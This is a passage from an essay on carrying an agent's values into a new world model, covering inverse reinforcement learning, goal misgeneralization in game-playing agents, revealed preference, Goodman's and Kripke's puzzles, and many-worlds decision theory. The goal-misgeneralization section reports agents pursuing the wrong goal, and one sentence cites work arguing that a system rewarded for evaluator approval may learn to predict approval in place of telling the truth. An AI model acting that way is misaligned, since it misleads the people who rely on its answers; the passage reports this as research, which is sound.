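Suppose the agent picked up clear quartz each of the 50 times it found some. If it assumes that its past mistakes were random and happened one time in ten, the chance of 50 in a row is 10⁻⁵⁰, so it will conclude that it wanted quartz. If it remembers that its old model had a single category for clear crystals, it will see one mistake repeated 50 times. But then it has to decide whether the category meant diamonds or clear crystals in general, which is the question it hoped to answer by replaying its behaviour. Someone who replied to the reader hoped that the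 method might still extend the old preferences a little, which it may do where the old model's errors didn't matter.

### What behaviour reveals about rewards

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent plans well, but even then its behaviour fits many different values. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified degeneracy as the main difficulty, meaning that the observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every course of action equally good. Armstrong and Mindermann later showed that behaviour fits any values if the observer assumes nothing about how the agent plans.

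They suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward, and a computer can find the answer efficiently. But the method is a rule for choosing among explanations, much like Colthurst's meta-preferences, and doesn't show that the agent had the chosen reward function.

An agent that always takes its best action gives away little about how much worse the others are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore studied agents that sometimes take inferior actions, and take them less often the worse they are. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent does a in state s, and let Q(s, a) be the total value it expects from doing so, including later rewards. Then

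Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = λ log (π(a | s) / π(b | s))

where λ measures how randomly the agent acts. An observer who knows λ can read differences in total value from how often the agent takes each action. The observer can't tell how much of the total is an immediate reward and how much comes from being in a good position afterwards.

Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can assign any value v(s) to each state and find exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the observed behaviour:

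f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over all s′

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the present one. With n states and k actions in each, the observer has to determine nk rewards, but the behaviour provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so n remain undetermined.

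Suppose a robot lives in a kitchen and a hall, and in each room it stays or crosses to the other with equal probability. One explanation is that all its rewards are zero. Another gives the kitchen a value of 10 and the hall a value of 0, with γ = 0.9. Leaving out a constant that all four share, the rewards are then:

| Action | Immediate reward | Discounted value of the next room | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
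| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Cross to the hall | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Try the door to the kitchen | −9 | 9 | 0 |

In each room, both actions have the same total, so the robot is indifferent between them. Suppose someone now locks the door on the hall side. A robot with zero rewards would still try the door half the time, but a robot with the rewards in the table would try it much less often, because it would lose 9 on each attempt and get nothing in return.

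An observer who saw the robot both before and after the door was locked could work out all four rewards, up to a shared constant. Cao and colleagues show that this holds generally for two environments that have the same rewards but differ enough in how actions lead from state to state. Seeing the agent act with two different discount rates can also be enough. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends these results slightly.

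The 2026 paper reports a proof that if transition probabilities are linearly independent across environments, what an observer learns will transfer to new environments, even if the rewards remain partly unknown.

The locked door separates the two explanations only because the table assigns the penalty of 9 to trying the door. If the robot incurred it on arriving in the kitchen, a failed attempt would carry no penalty, and the two robots would behave alike in both houses. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes a different problem with rewards that depend on where an action leads. When an action has several possible results, behaviour depends only on their average reward.

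The coin-collecting robot's sweep has an even chance of sending the coin into the jar or the street. If the robot's behaviour shows that the sweep is worth 5, rewards of 10 for the jar and 0 for the street fit, but so do 0 and 10, or any other pair that averages 5. If a better arm then raises the chance of the jar to 0.9, the first pair makes the sweep worth 9 and the second makes it worth 1. Rewards of −126.25 for the jar and 136.25 for the street make it worth −100. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every action whose probabilities have changed, an observer can choose rewards that fit the old behaviour and give the action any value. They note that this depends on letting rewards vary with an action's outcome, so it doesn't apply to the rewards in the table.

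Direct comparisons between short stretches of behaviour can reveal more. Suppose someone repeatedly judges which of two stretches is better, and errs more often when their values are close, according to a known formula. With unlimited data, these judgements determine the reward of every possible step. Perfect judgements would give only the order of the stretches, but the error rates also show how far apart their values are. Von Neumann and Morgenstern got this information from choices between gambles.

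Later papers have extended the theory without removing the basic ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the free choice of v(s) as the standard result, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version for much more general sets of states and actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses a convention to select one reward function, but warns that it need not be the agent's own if the assumptions about behaviour are wrong. For agents that respond to one another, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks rewards that approximately preserve the agents' best responses instead of trying to recover the exact rewards.

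An agent in an ontological crisis can't easily use the results about varied environments, because it chose all its past actions using the old model, even though those actions may have involved many houses and doors. At best, it can recover the rewards it attached to the old model's states, which it already had. The particle model changes what the agent expects its actions to do, and its old behaviour constrains its new choices least where those expectations change.

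### Agents that agreed in training

Experiments with video games show that the ambiguity matters in practice. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent pursuing the coin would have earned the same rewards as one heading right. When the researchers moved the coin, the trained agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

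Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. So a few cases that separate two goals can be more useful than many that don't. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies this by selecting levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. When only 1 per cent of the original levels in one maze game separated the two goals, its methods produced the right goal and ordinary training didn't.

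*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned to go for the coin by continuing to train, without reward information, on the altered levels. The agent could learn from those levels that the coin and the end of the level were different things, but not which one the earlier rewards had been for, so its preference for coins must have come from the design of the algorithm.

In the newest of these experiments, Brown and Young (2026, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*) studied whole rankings. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some had one goal, and others learned a second goal after the first. The researchers then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, each pair 100 times, and recorded which object it reached first.

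The agents mostly chose consistently between two objects, although training had not rewarded them for doing so. A single score for each object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the rest. The rankings also depended on each agent's training history. An agent trained to seek black diamonds and then red crosses kept some of its preference for the features of black diamonds. It could therefore rank new objects differently from an agent trained only to seek red crosses, even though both would head for a red cross if it were the only object in the maze.

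These agents extended their old preferences in an orderly way, but the pattern came from their training history and the kind of network they used. Brown and Young found that shape generally mattered more than colour. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. We can't infer from either tendency what the agents should have wanted. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history, so chance may explain some of the differences between their agents.

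A similar ambiguity can arise when the goal is honesty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that a system rewarded for answers its evaluators approve of may learn to predict their approval instead of telling the truth, even if the evaluators made no mistakes during training.

### When old choices do constrain new ones

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that two agents can act identically in one setting and make different decisions in another. But under certain assumptions, an observer can use an agent's behaviour to bound how strongly it would prefer one decision to another, and can sometimes rule out a dangerous decision without knowing exactly what the agent will do.

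Economists have a particularly clear example of this. A shopper has £10 to spend on two goods that each cost £1 a unit, and buys five of each. Later the first good costs £2, the second still costs £1, and she has £15. She can still afford her old basket, because 2 × 5 + 5 = 15. Let x be the amount of the first good she now buys. If she spends everything, she buys 15 − 2x of the second, and at the old prices this new basket would have cost

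x + (15 − 2x) = 15 − x

If x is more than 5, the new basket would have cost less than £10 at the old prices. She could have bought it then with money left over, but she chose five of each. Choosing it now, when she can still afford five of each, would contradict that choice, so she can't consistently buy more than five of the first good. Her budget would stretch to 7.5, so a single old purchase rules out a third of her new options.

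A shopper reveals basket a to be at least as good as basket b if she buys a when she can afford b. Her purchases are consistent if, when a chain of such comparisons leads from a to b, she never buys b while a costs less than she is spending. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases is consistent in this sense exactly when some utility function that rises with the amount of each good explains all of them. Hal Varian (1982) put the condition into its now standard form and showed how to calculate which purchases at new prices would be consistent with the old ones.

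Many utility functions usually remain. Suppose the shopper's second purchase is four of the first good and seven of the second. Both of these functions explain everything she has bought:

u(x, y) = min(x + y − 10, x + y/2 − 6.5)

v(x, y) = min(x + y − 10, 4x + 2y − 29)

Both utility functions, u and v, assign 0 to her first basket and 1 to her second, and neither assigns a higher utility to any other basket she could have afforded than to the one she bought. But they disagree about a basket of three and eight, which u values at 0.5, above her first basket, and v values at −1, below it. More purchases would narrow the range of functions that fit her choices, but might never reduce it to one.

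The bounds hold because each basket is an amount of the same two goods, more of either is better, and the shopper's tastes stay the same. A bare list of situations lacks this structure, and a new world model can remove part of it by changing what the goods are. Suppose the first good was jade and the shop now sells only jadeite. A basket of seven pieces of jadeite and one of the other good may look like one she passed up, but that basket held seven pieces of jade of unknown kind, so she doesn't contradict herself if she buys the jadeite.

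### Grue emeralds and quus

Two well-known puzzles in philosophy are about continuing a pattern beyond the cases that established it. In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman defined "grue" so that it applies to things examined before some future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we assume that all emeralds are green, we expect those first examined after the date to be green, but if we assume that all emeralds are grue, we expect them to be blue.

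"Grue" seems more complicated than "green" only to people who start with "green" and "blue". Suppose "bleen" means blue before the date and green afterwards. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could then define "green" as grue before the date and bleen afterwards. Goodman's answer was that people have long used "green", but not "grue", to make successful predictions.

Saul Kripke posed a puzzle about meaning in 1982. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. The function "quus" gives the same answers as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. All your past additions fit both functions, so a sceptic can ask what makes it true that you meant plus, and that your answer to 68 + 57 should be 125 rather than 5. You can't answer by describing how you are disposed to calculate, because the sceptic is asking what you ought to say, and your dispositions only show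 what you would say, including your mistakes.

A utility function modelled on quus would match the old one on every counterpart of an old situation and reverse its preferences everywhere else, yet it would pass the order-preservation test. A jeweller can test whether emeralds are grue by waiting until the date and looking at one, but the agent has no such test for its new utility function, just as it had none for the two clocks.

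The main views on translating values can all be used to reject the reversed function, but they require different assumptions. Yudkowsky's rescue principle extends categories people already use, such as warmth. Goodman's point about past success gives some reason to prefer those categories to invented ones, but it gives no reason to prefer either of two clocks that have matched throughout human history.

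De Blanc can say that new situations that behave like old ones should have similar values. This is easy to defend if the agent cares only about how things behave, but much harder if it might find something in the new model better than anything it knew before. A theorist could account for such discoveries by appealing to how the agent would react once informed. The theorist would then have to explain why those reactions reveal the old values instead of replacing them, a problem close to Kripke's complaint about dispositions.

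Someone who prefers simple functions, as Kosoy sometimes does, has to choose a language in which to measure simplicity. The robot's old language made "coin" a basic term, and its new one makes "electron" basic. A rule that is short in one may be very long in the other, so the agent could exclude the reversed function in both languages and still get a different value for half a coin in each.

Kripke's solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, was that we can call an addition correct because people agree on how to add. A child who answers 5 hasn't mastered "plus" by the standards of everyone else who uses it. Arbital's advice that an agent ask its programmers about doubtful cases similarly relies on other people's judgment. Asking them would rule out the reversed function at once, since no programmer wants it. It would help less with the happy woman's trip if the programmers disagreed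 about which clock to use.

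## Many-worlds quantum mechanics as a worked case

Philosophers of physics have argued for decades about how adopting the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics as a world model should affect people's preferences. On this interpretation, every possible result of a gamble on a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. Someone who used to rank gambles by expected utility, treating each as having a single uncertain result, then has to rank futures in which she both wins and loses.

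### Amplitudes, branches and weights

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by a state, which assigns a number called an amplitude to each possible result of a measurement. For example, measuring an electron's spin in a given direction gives either "up" or "down". Suppose a physicist prepares an electron with an amplitude of √(2/3) for up and √(1/3) for down. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of the size of its amplitude, so up has a probability of 2/3 and down has a probability of 1/3. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex numbers, so they can cancel each other out.

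Until someone makes a measurement, the state changes according to a deterministic equation. If the same equation governs the measuring device and the physicist who reads it, the measurement leaves a combined state with two parts, one in which the electron is up and she has seen "up", and another in which it is down and she has seen "down". Textbooks add a rule that one part survives at random and the other vanishes. In 1957, Hugh Everett proposed dropping this rule. Both parts then remain, and each contains a version of the physicist who remembers only one result.

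The two parts quickly stop affecting each other in any detectable way, a process called decoherence. Each part then behaves like a separate world, or branch, whose weight is the square of the size of its amplitude. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, revised 2026), the physicist Lev Vaidman calls this weight the branch's measure of existence. People cannot feel their branch's weight. Even in a branch of tiny weight, their bodies feel as heavy and lights look as bright as in any other.

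### A gamble whose results all happen

Suppose a gambler can bet on the electron. The bet gives her a utility of 100 if the spin is up and 0 if it is down, and she can have a sure 60 instead. Before she hears of Everett, she values the bet at

(2/3) × 100 + (1/3) × 0 ≈ 66.7

and takes it. Then she becomes convinced that Everett was right. She now expects one successor to have 100 and another to have 0, and she isn't uncertain about either. Her utility function still covers each successor's situation, but she no longer knows how to combine the two numbers. In *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes a recent convert to Everett's theory in this position. The convert has lost the probabilities that used to guide his choices, and he can't wait for a replacement, because doing nothing is also a choice.

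The obvious counterpart of the old bet is a future that branches with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. If the gambler matches every old gamble this way, she passes the order-preservation test by valuing each branching future at its expected utility, with branch weights in place of probabilities. An agent following this rule makes the same bets as one that believes in chance and has the same utilities. The rule is also the recommended default under Yudkowsky's rescue principle, which implies that if chance turns out to consist of branch weight, people should feel about weight as they felt about chance.

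Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, quotes an argument by David Papineau that Everettians may stipulate that weight should guide their choices. People want good results, not probable ones, and Papineau thinks nobody has explained why it is wise to choose actions that make good results probable. Everettians would then be no worse off than anyone else if they couldn't explain their own rule. Price thinks the ordinary case needs no explanation. He compares probabilities to a map on which people mark where to find water. Someone looking for water needs no further reason to use the map, and probabilities likewise exist to guide people who don't know what will happen. An Everettian who knows that everything will happen has no obvious use for such a guide.

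The evidence for quantum mechanics provides a better argument for keeping the old rule. Physicists accept the theory because the frequencies they observe match the Born rule. Greaves points out that if the branch weights mean nothing, Everett's theory predicts only that every sequence of results occurs in some branch, and no observed frequency could support it. So an agent that adopted the theory because of laboratory statistics has already treated high-weight branches as the ones to expect. But this doesn't determine how much the agent should care about the other branches, since it could expect to find itself among the winners and still worry about the loser.

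### Deutsch's proof

The physicist David Deutsch thought that the old rule needed no stipulation, because a rational agent could derive it. Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, removes every mention of probability from both quantum mechanics and decision theory. He keeps four assumptions about the agent's preferences:

- Transitivity, which von Neumann and Morgenstern also assumed.
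- Additivity: receiving two payoffs separately is worth the sum of the two.
- Substitutability: replacing part of a game with something of equal value leaves the value of the whole game unchanged.
- The zero-sum rule: if two players only exchange payoffs with each other, the values of their two positions add up to zero.

Let V be the value of a game that pays x₁ if the spin is up and x₂ if it is down, with equal amplitudes. By additivity, taking x₁ + x₂ away from both payoffs lowers the value by the same amount. The new game pays −x₂ for up and −x₁ for down, and it is worth V − x₁ − x₂. Now consider the banker in the original game, who receives −x₁ for up and −x₂ for down. By the zero-sum rule, the banker's position is worth −V. The banker's payoffs are those of the new game with up and down exchanged, and since the amplitudes are equal, the exchange shouldn't matter. So

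V − x₁ − x₂ = −V, and therefore V = ½(x₁ + x₂)

With payoffs of 100 and 0, the game is worth 50. Deutsch extends the result to any number of equal amplitudes, then to unequal ones by dividing the larger into equal parts. The gambler's bet divides into three equal parts that pay 100, 100 and 0, which average 66.7.

Howard Barnum and colleagues soon pointed out that exchanging up and down needs an assumption Deutsch hadn't stated. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) sets out this assumption, which is that a game must keep its value when someone transforms the electron's state and the measured quantity in the same way.

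Deutsch's zero-sum rule, which requires the values of playing a game and acting as its banker to add up to zero, also excludes some agents from the start. Suppose an agent values a branching future only by how its worst-off successor fares. Playing for 100 or 0 is then worth 0, and acting as banker, for −100 or 0, is worth −100. These values don't add up to zero, so the rule excludes this agent. Deutsch defends the rule by observing that it is trivially true in a world without chance, where each game has one payoff, but an agent who adopts Everett's view has to evaluate games in which both payoffs occur. Deutsch admits that applying ordinary decision theory in a quantum world at all is a substantive assumption.

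### Wallace's theorem

The philosopher David Wallace rebuilt the proof on more explicit assumptions. In the version that Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, presents, four axioms guarantee that the agent has enough options. It can give all its successors any reward, split a branch in any proportions, erase records that nobody cares about, and make small changes to anything it can do. Six more axioms restrict its preferences:

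| Axiom | What it requires of the agent |
|---|---|
| Ordering | It has complete and transitive preferences among its actions |
| Diachronic consistency | If its successors in every branch would prefer one continuation to another, it prefers that continuation now |
| Microstate indifference | It ignores physical details too fine to change the large-scale situation |
| Branching indifference | It doesn't mind a branch splitting if nobody's reward changes |
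| State supervenience | Its preferences depend only on the physical states its actions produce |
| Solution continuity | A small enough change to two actions never reverses its preference between them |

Wallace compares a bet that pays on spin up with a bet that pays on spin down, where the two outcomes have equal amplitudes. Suppose that after either bet, the winner and the loser both erase every record of the spin and keep only their rewards. The two bets then leave the world in the same physical state, so by state supervenience the agent must value them equally. The agent's successors don't mind erasing the records, even if doing so causes more branching, so by diachronic consistency the agent doesn't mind it either. The agent must therefore also value the bets equally without the erasure.

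In the gambler's bet, the winning branch has a weight of 2/3 and the losing branch 1/3. Suppose the winner measures a second electron, whose two possible results have equal amplitudes, and ignores the result. This splits the winning branch into two branches of weight 1/3 and makes nobody worse off. The argument from symmetry now applies to the three equal branches, so the gambler must value her bet exactly as she values a bet that pays on two of the three equally weighted results of a single measurement.

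Wallace assigns numbers to rewards using von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, with weights instead of probabilities. He proves that if all ten axioms hold, the agent has a utility function u, unique except for the choice of zero and unit, and prefers one action to another exactly when its weighted average of u is higher, so the agent must treat weights as if they were probabilities.

However, the theorem doesn't require u to be the agent's old utility function. Suppose that after her conversion the gambler uses these numbers:

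| | Old utility | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 100 | 100 |
| The sure payment | 60 | 80 |
| Losing | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the bet | 66.7 | 66.7 |

She ranks the three outcomes as before and obeys all of Wallace's axioms, but she now refuses the bet. Wallace accepts that people may revise their utilities in this way when they recognise the ethical consequences of Everett's theory, though he isn't inclined to himself. So his theorem derives the role of the weights but not the whole old ranking of gambles. To get the whole ranking, the agent must also keep the old spacing between the outcomes' utilities, as Karni and Vierø's axiom of invariant risk preferences requires.

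### Weights as degrees of care

Greaves doesn't think the Everettian is uncertain about anything relevant. A person about to measure an electron knows exactly what will happen, including to her. In Greaves's view, the numbers in Deutsch's theory measure how much the person cares about each of her futures. The reasons she would have to care about a single future also lead her to care about all of them when she expects several.

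This makes sense of the rule but weakens the proof. Deutsch's argument tacitly assumed what Wallace named measurement neutrality, that an agent shouldn't care how a device measures a given quantity as long as the state and the payoffs are the same. Greaves thinks this is hard to justify once uncertainty has gone. She concludes that Everettians should accept something close to a primitive principle, that it is rational to act as if the Born rule were true. For her, the axioms show that this principle is coherent, but they won't persuade someone who rejects it. (In Wallace's later proof, measurement neutrality follows from the other axioms.)

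Vaidman tries to restore some uncertainty. In his example, an experimenter takes a sleeping pill, and while he is asleep his assistants move him to room A or room B depending on the result of a quantum measurement. Each successor wakes with his eyes shut and can sensibly ask which room he is in. If room A's branch has a weight of 1/3, Vaidman wants both successors to give A a probability of 1/3, a value he says has to be postulated. From it he draws the principle of behaviour that people care about their successor worlds in proportion to those worlds' measures of existence.

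He does argue for the proportion. If probability depends only on measure, branches of equal measure have equal probabilities, and the experimenters can split a larger branch into equal ones by making extra measurements whose results don't matter to them. This is Wallace's step with the second electron, and it also assumes that extra splitting makes no difference.

Greaves and Vaidman therefore both assume the old ranking of gambles, or something that immediately implies it. This isn't necessarily a fault, because any agent that carries its values into a new model has to assume something about what it valued, and caring in proportion to weight is a natural continuation of caring in proportion to probability. But Greaves and Vaidman can't use their principles to refute someone who wants to rank branching futures differently.

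### The loser is real too

Price thinks there may be good reason to rank them differently, because a new ontology makes new preferences possible ("Where goes ontology, there a possible preference"). In each of the gambler's old gambles, only one of the possible futures would ever exist. In Everett's theory they all exist, so she can care about how rewards are distributed among them.

Price illustrates this with an imagined accident at Bondi Beach. A shark bites off his right leg, and a clinic offers to copy his left leg and attach the copy. He would accept a small risk of losing the other leg or dying under the anaesthetic. Then he learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body, take the leg they need from the copy, and leave a legless man in another ward, who will wake up to find that "he" signed the consent form. Price is much less happy about this version, and learning that the other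 ward is in a branch of very low weight doesn't comfort him.

In an ordinary operation, Price could ignore the version of himself who loses both legs because he was confident that this person would never exist. An Everettian can't ignore the loser in a low-weight branch for that reason, because that person certainly exists. According to Price, the Everettian needs another reason to treat that person like someone who almost certainly doesn't exist.

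Suppose the gambler cares only about her worst-off successor. The bet leaves one successor with 0 and the sure payment leaves everyone with 60, so she takes the payment. Price also mentions milder attitudes. A person might refuse to let any successor fall below some minimum just to give the others modest gains, or might buy lottery tickets because a small sacrifice by most successors makes it certain that one wins the jackpot.

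Greaves replied that problems of fair distribution concern different people, whereas the gambler's successors in the various branches are all the gambler. Price doesn't think this matters, because decision theory is about what a person cares about now, whoever will be affected. A dying parent can rank her children's futures without expecting to live through any of them. Price seems right about what decision theory permits. But many people accept a hardship for their own later benefit that they wouldn't impose on someone else, so whether the successors count as one person may affect how much inequality the gambler will tolerate between them.

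Wallace's main answer is that caring only about one's worst-off successor violates continuity. An agent with this preference chooses a sure 100 over a sure 60, but switches to the 60 if the other option gives nothing in branches with even a trillionth of the total weight. No physical agent could control its actions precisely enough to follow such a preference. Nearly every action also leads to disaster in some branch of minute weight, so the agent would find nearly all its actions equally bad. An agent that merely gives extra importance to badly off successors avoids both problems, and Wallace's theory can accommodate it by lowering the utility of bad outcomes.

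It can't accommodate someone who dislikes inequality between branches as such. Price imagines leaving $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Nobody is worse off under the second will, but many people would think it unfair. An Everettian who felt this way about her branches would want to stop some successors from accepting an extra $100 that harms nobody, which violates diachronic consistency.

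Wallace thinks that such conflicts would make planning impossible, because people branch all the time. An agent that regarded its successors as rivals would have to treat every later decision as somebody else's. This is a strong reason to avoid conflict with one's successors over everything, but a weaker reason to reject an occasional preference for fairness. People already bind their later selves sometimes, as when they ask a friend not to let them order a third glass of wine.

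In an example by the philosopher Adam Elga, a student prefers physics to history but would most like to have one successor study each subject. Wallace asks what stops the successor who got history from switching to physics. If nothing does and he would like to switch, the student's plan violates diachronic consistency. If he doesn't want to switch, he values studying history as part of the arrangement more than studying history alone, so the two are different rewards. Wallace notes that a student in a single world could feel the same about letting a coin decide. That is true, but the usual defence of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition is that only one result of a gamble will occur, so the others can't make it better or worse. This defence doesn't apply to the Everettian student, because both results occur.

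### Counting branches and weighing people

Another alternative gives every branch the same importance, whatever its weight. The gambler's bet has one winning branch and one losing branch, so a branch counter values it at 50 and takes the sure 60. If the winner then measures a second electron, two of the three branches are winning ones, and the bet is worth 66.7. The branch counter could therefore make a bad bet attractive by planning for the winner to measure more electrons afterwards, even though the measurements don't benefit the winner.

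Wallace rejects branch counting because it violates branching indifference and diachronic consistency together. He also argues that quantum mechanics doesn't define a number of branches, because decoherence separates them only approximately and any count depends on how finely someone chooses to describe them. This is probably his most convincing reply, because it rests on the physics rather than on a view about what rational people want. Price accepts it, but points out that an agent could treat every outcome as deserving consideration without counting branches or comparing their numbers.

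The philosopher David Albert proposed a deliberately silly rule to show that weights need a defence. An agent multiplies each branch's weight by its successor's body mass, on the ground that there is more of him where he is fatter. Applied to the gambler, the rules give these values:

| Rule | Value of the bet | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Branch weight | 66.7 | The bet |
| Branch count, two branches | 50 | The sure 60 |
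| Branch count, after the winner splits | 66.7 | The bet |
| Weight times mass, winner 60 kg and loser 120 kg | 50 | The sure 60 |
| Worst-off successor | 0 | The sure 60 |

Wallace replies that Albert's agent doesn't care about dieting for its own sake, yet wants its lucky successors to gain weight and its unlucky ones to lose it. The agent would have to hire minders to enforce this on successors who see no point in it. The reply defeats the fatness rule, since nobody wants to be that agent. It is weaker against Price, whose egalitarian has a recognisable reason for her preference.

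Albert objects more generally that a good reason to behave as though the world were a certain way doesn't show that the world is that way. The physicist Adrian Kent endorses this objection in *One world versus many* (2009). It matters a great deal to someone who wants Everett's theory to explain why physicists observe the frequencies they do, but less for carrying over preferences, because an agent that only wants to know which bets to accept doesn't need weights to be probabilities in any further sense. Kent's other main objection, which bears directly on preferences, is that Savage's axioms were a disputed account of rational choice even in one uncertain world, and he sees no reason to expect that extending them to many worlds will work better.

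In *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Mandolesi (2018) concludes that the proof's problems are in its concepts and axioms. He had checked its formal side in an earlier paper. He denies that the proof shows Everettians would be rational to follow the Born rule. One of his worries is that the proof is circular. Decoherence never completely removes the interference between branches, and physicists ignore the remainder because its amplitude is tiny. That is reasonable if a tiny amplitude means a tiny probability, but the proof was supposed to establish this link. Greaves acknowledges a similar difficulty with branches of extremely low amplitude.

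Some successors will also do well by ignoring the Born rule. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) argues that Everettians can't answer this by saying that rational agents are more likely to succeed, because they haven't yet derived any notion of likelihood. Wallace had earlier compared the unlucky successors to people misled by true statistics. In his example, a government says that it openly watches one person in ten million, chosen at random, and many suspect the real number is far higher. Anyone who learns they are being watched should conclude that the government is lying, even though five or six people in Britain will be wrong if it is telling the truth.

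The comparison works because the misled are a tiny minority of the population, but in Everett's theory they are a minority only by weight. Suppose the physicist measures 100 electrons prepared like the gambler's. By weight, about 93 per cent of her successors see "up" at least 60 times. If each measurement produced two branches and every branch counted equally, only about 3 per cent would. *The measure problem in no-collapse (many worlds) quantum mechanics* (2015) makes the same point about long runs of measurements, and finds nothing in the theory that privileges weight over other measures. Wallace can again reply that there is no true count of branches. That reply rules out one rival measure but doesn't show that weight is the right one.

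### Two old situations that resemble branching

The dispute is largely about counterparts. A branching future resembles a gamble, but it also resembles a division of goods among several people, and the gambler's old ranking may cover both. Suppose she would take a 2/3 chance of 100 over a sure 60 for herself, but if she were providing for three children, she would rather give each of them 60 than give 100 to two and nothing to the third. After the winner's extra measurement, her bet has three equal branches, and the two old preferences conflict:

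| Old situation taken as the counterpart | Old preference | Required ranking of branching futures |
|---|---|---|
| A gamble for one person | A 2/3 chance of 100 over a sure 60 | 100, 100, 0 above 60, 60, 60 |
| A division among three people | 60 each over 100, 100 and nothing | 60, 60, 60 above 100, 100, 0 |

She can pass the order-preservation test with either set of counterparts, but not with both.

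The evidence for quantum mechanics favours comparing branches to the outcomes of a gamble rather than to a set of children. It matches branch weights to the frequencies that people used to explain by chance, and cautious and reckless people can accept this match on the same evidence. Nothing about a set of children corresponds to weight. But the match only determines which weight replaces which probability. If the gambler neglected unlikely losers because she thought they probably wouldn't exist, her old attitude to risk rested on a belief she has given up. She then has no more reason to keep that attitude than Williams's drinker has to keep wanting what is in the bottle after learning that it isn't gin.

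The choice of counterparts also matters for single outcomes. In the gambler's old world model, "she bets and wins" and "she bets and loses" were different outcomes. She can easily preserve her preference for winning if their counterparts are branches. But if their counterparts are whole universes, both outcomes correspond to the same universe, which contains a winner and a loser. No new ranking can then preserve her preference, because it would have to place that universe above itself. So the gambler should match outcomes with branches. Whole branching universes are then new situations, and she has to extend her old preferences to rank them.

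Of the three readings of the test for split cases, the average reading favours the bet, but the all-parts reading doesn't, since the loser's branch is worse than the sure 60. Jeffrey's rule justified averaging because a proposition could be true in one of several incompatible ways and the agent didn't know which. In Everett's universe, the winner and the loser both exist, so the gambler can appeal to Jeffrey's rule only after deciding that branch weights should serve as probabilities.

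No foreseeable experiment would settle which extension is right. To distinguish Everett's theory from one in which states collapse, physicists would have to undo a measurement completely, including everything that happened in the detector. Even that would show whether the other branches exist, but not how much to care about them. A mathematical result could help select the weights. *The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight* (2026) derives them from conditions on how weights should behave when someone describes branches in finer detail, and makes no claims about rational choice. This strengthens the case for squared amplitudes over other measures, but does not answer Price's question about why weight should matter.

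The gambler might learn more by asking what she thought, before she had heard of Everett, about being copied. Copies of her are more like branches than her children are, because each copy remembers her past. Suppose she would have let the Bondi surgeons make a legless copy as readily as she would have accepted an equal risk of losing both legs. Then she already treated real successors as she treated possible ones, and she has good reason to keep her old ranking of gambles. If she would have refused the copying, that preference was also part of her old ranking. Most people have probably never formed a settled view about such copies, and they can't derive one from the ordinary bets they have made.
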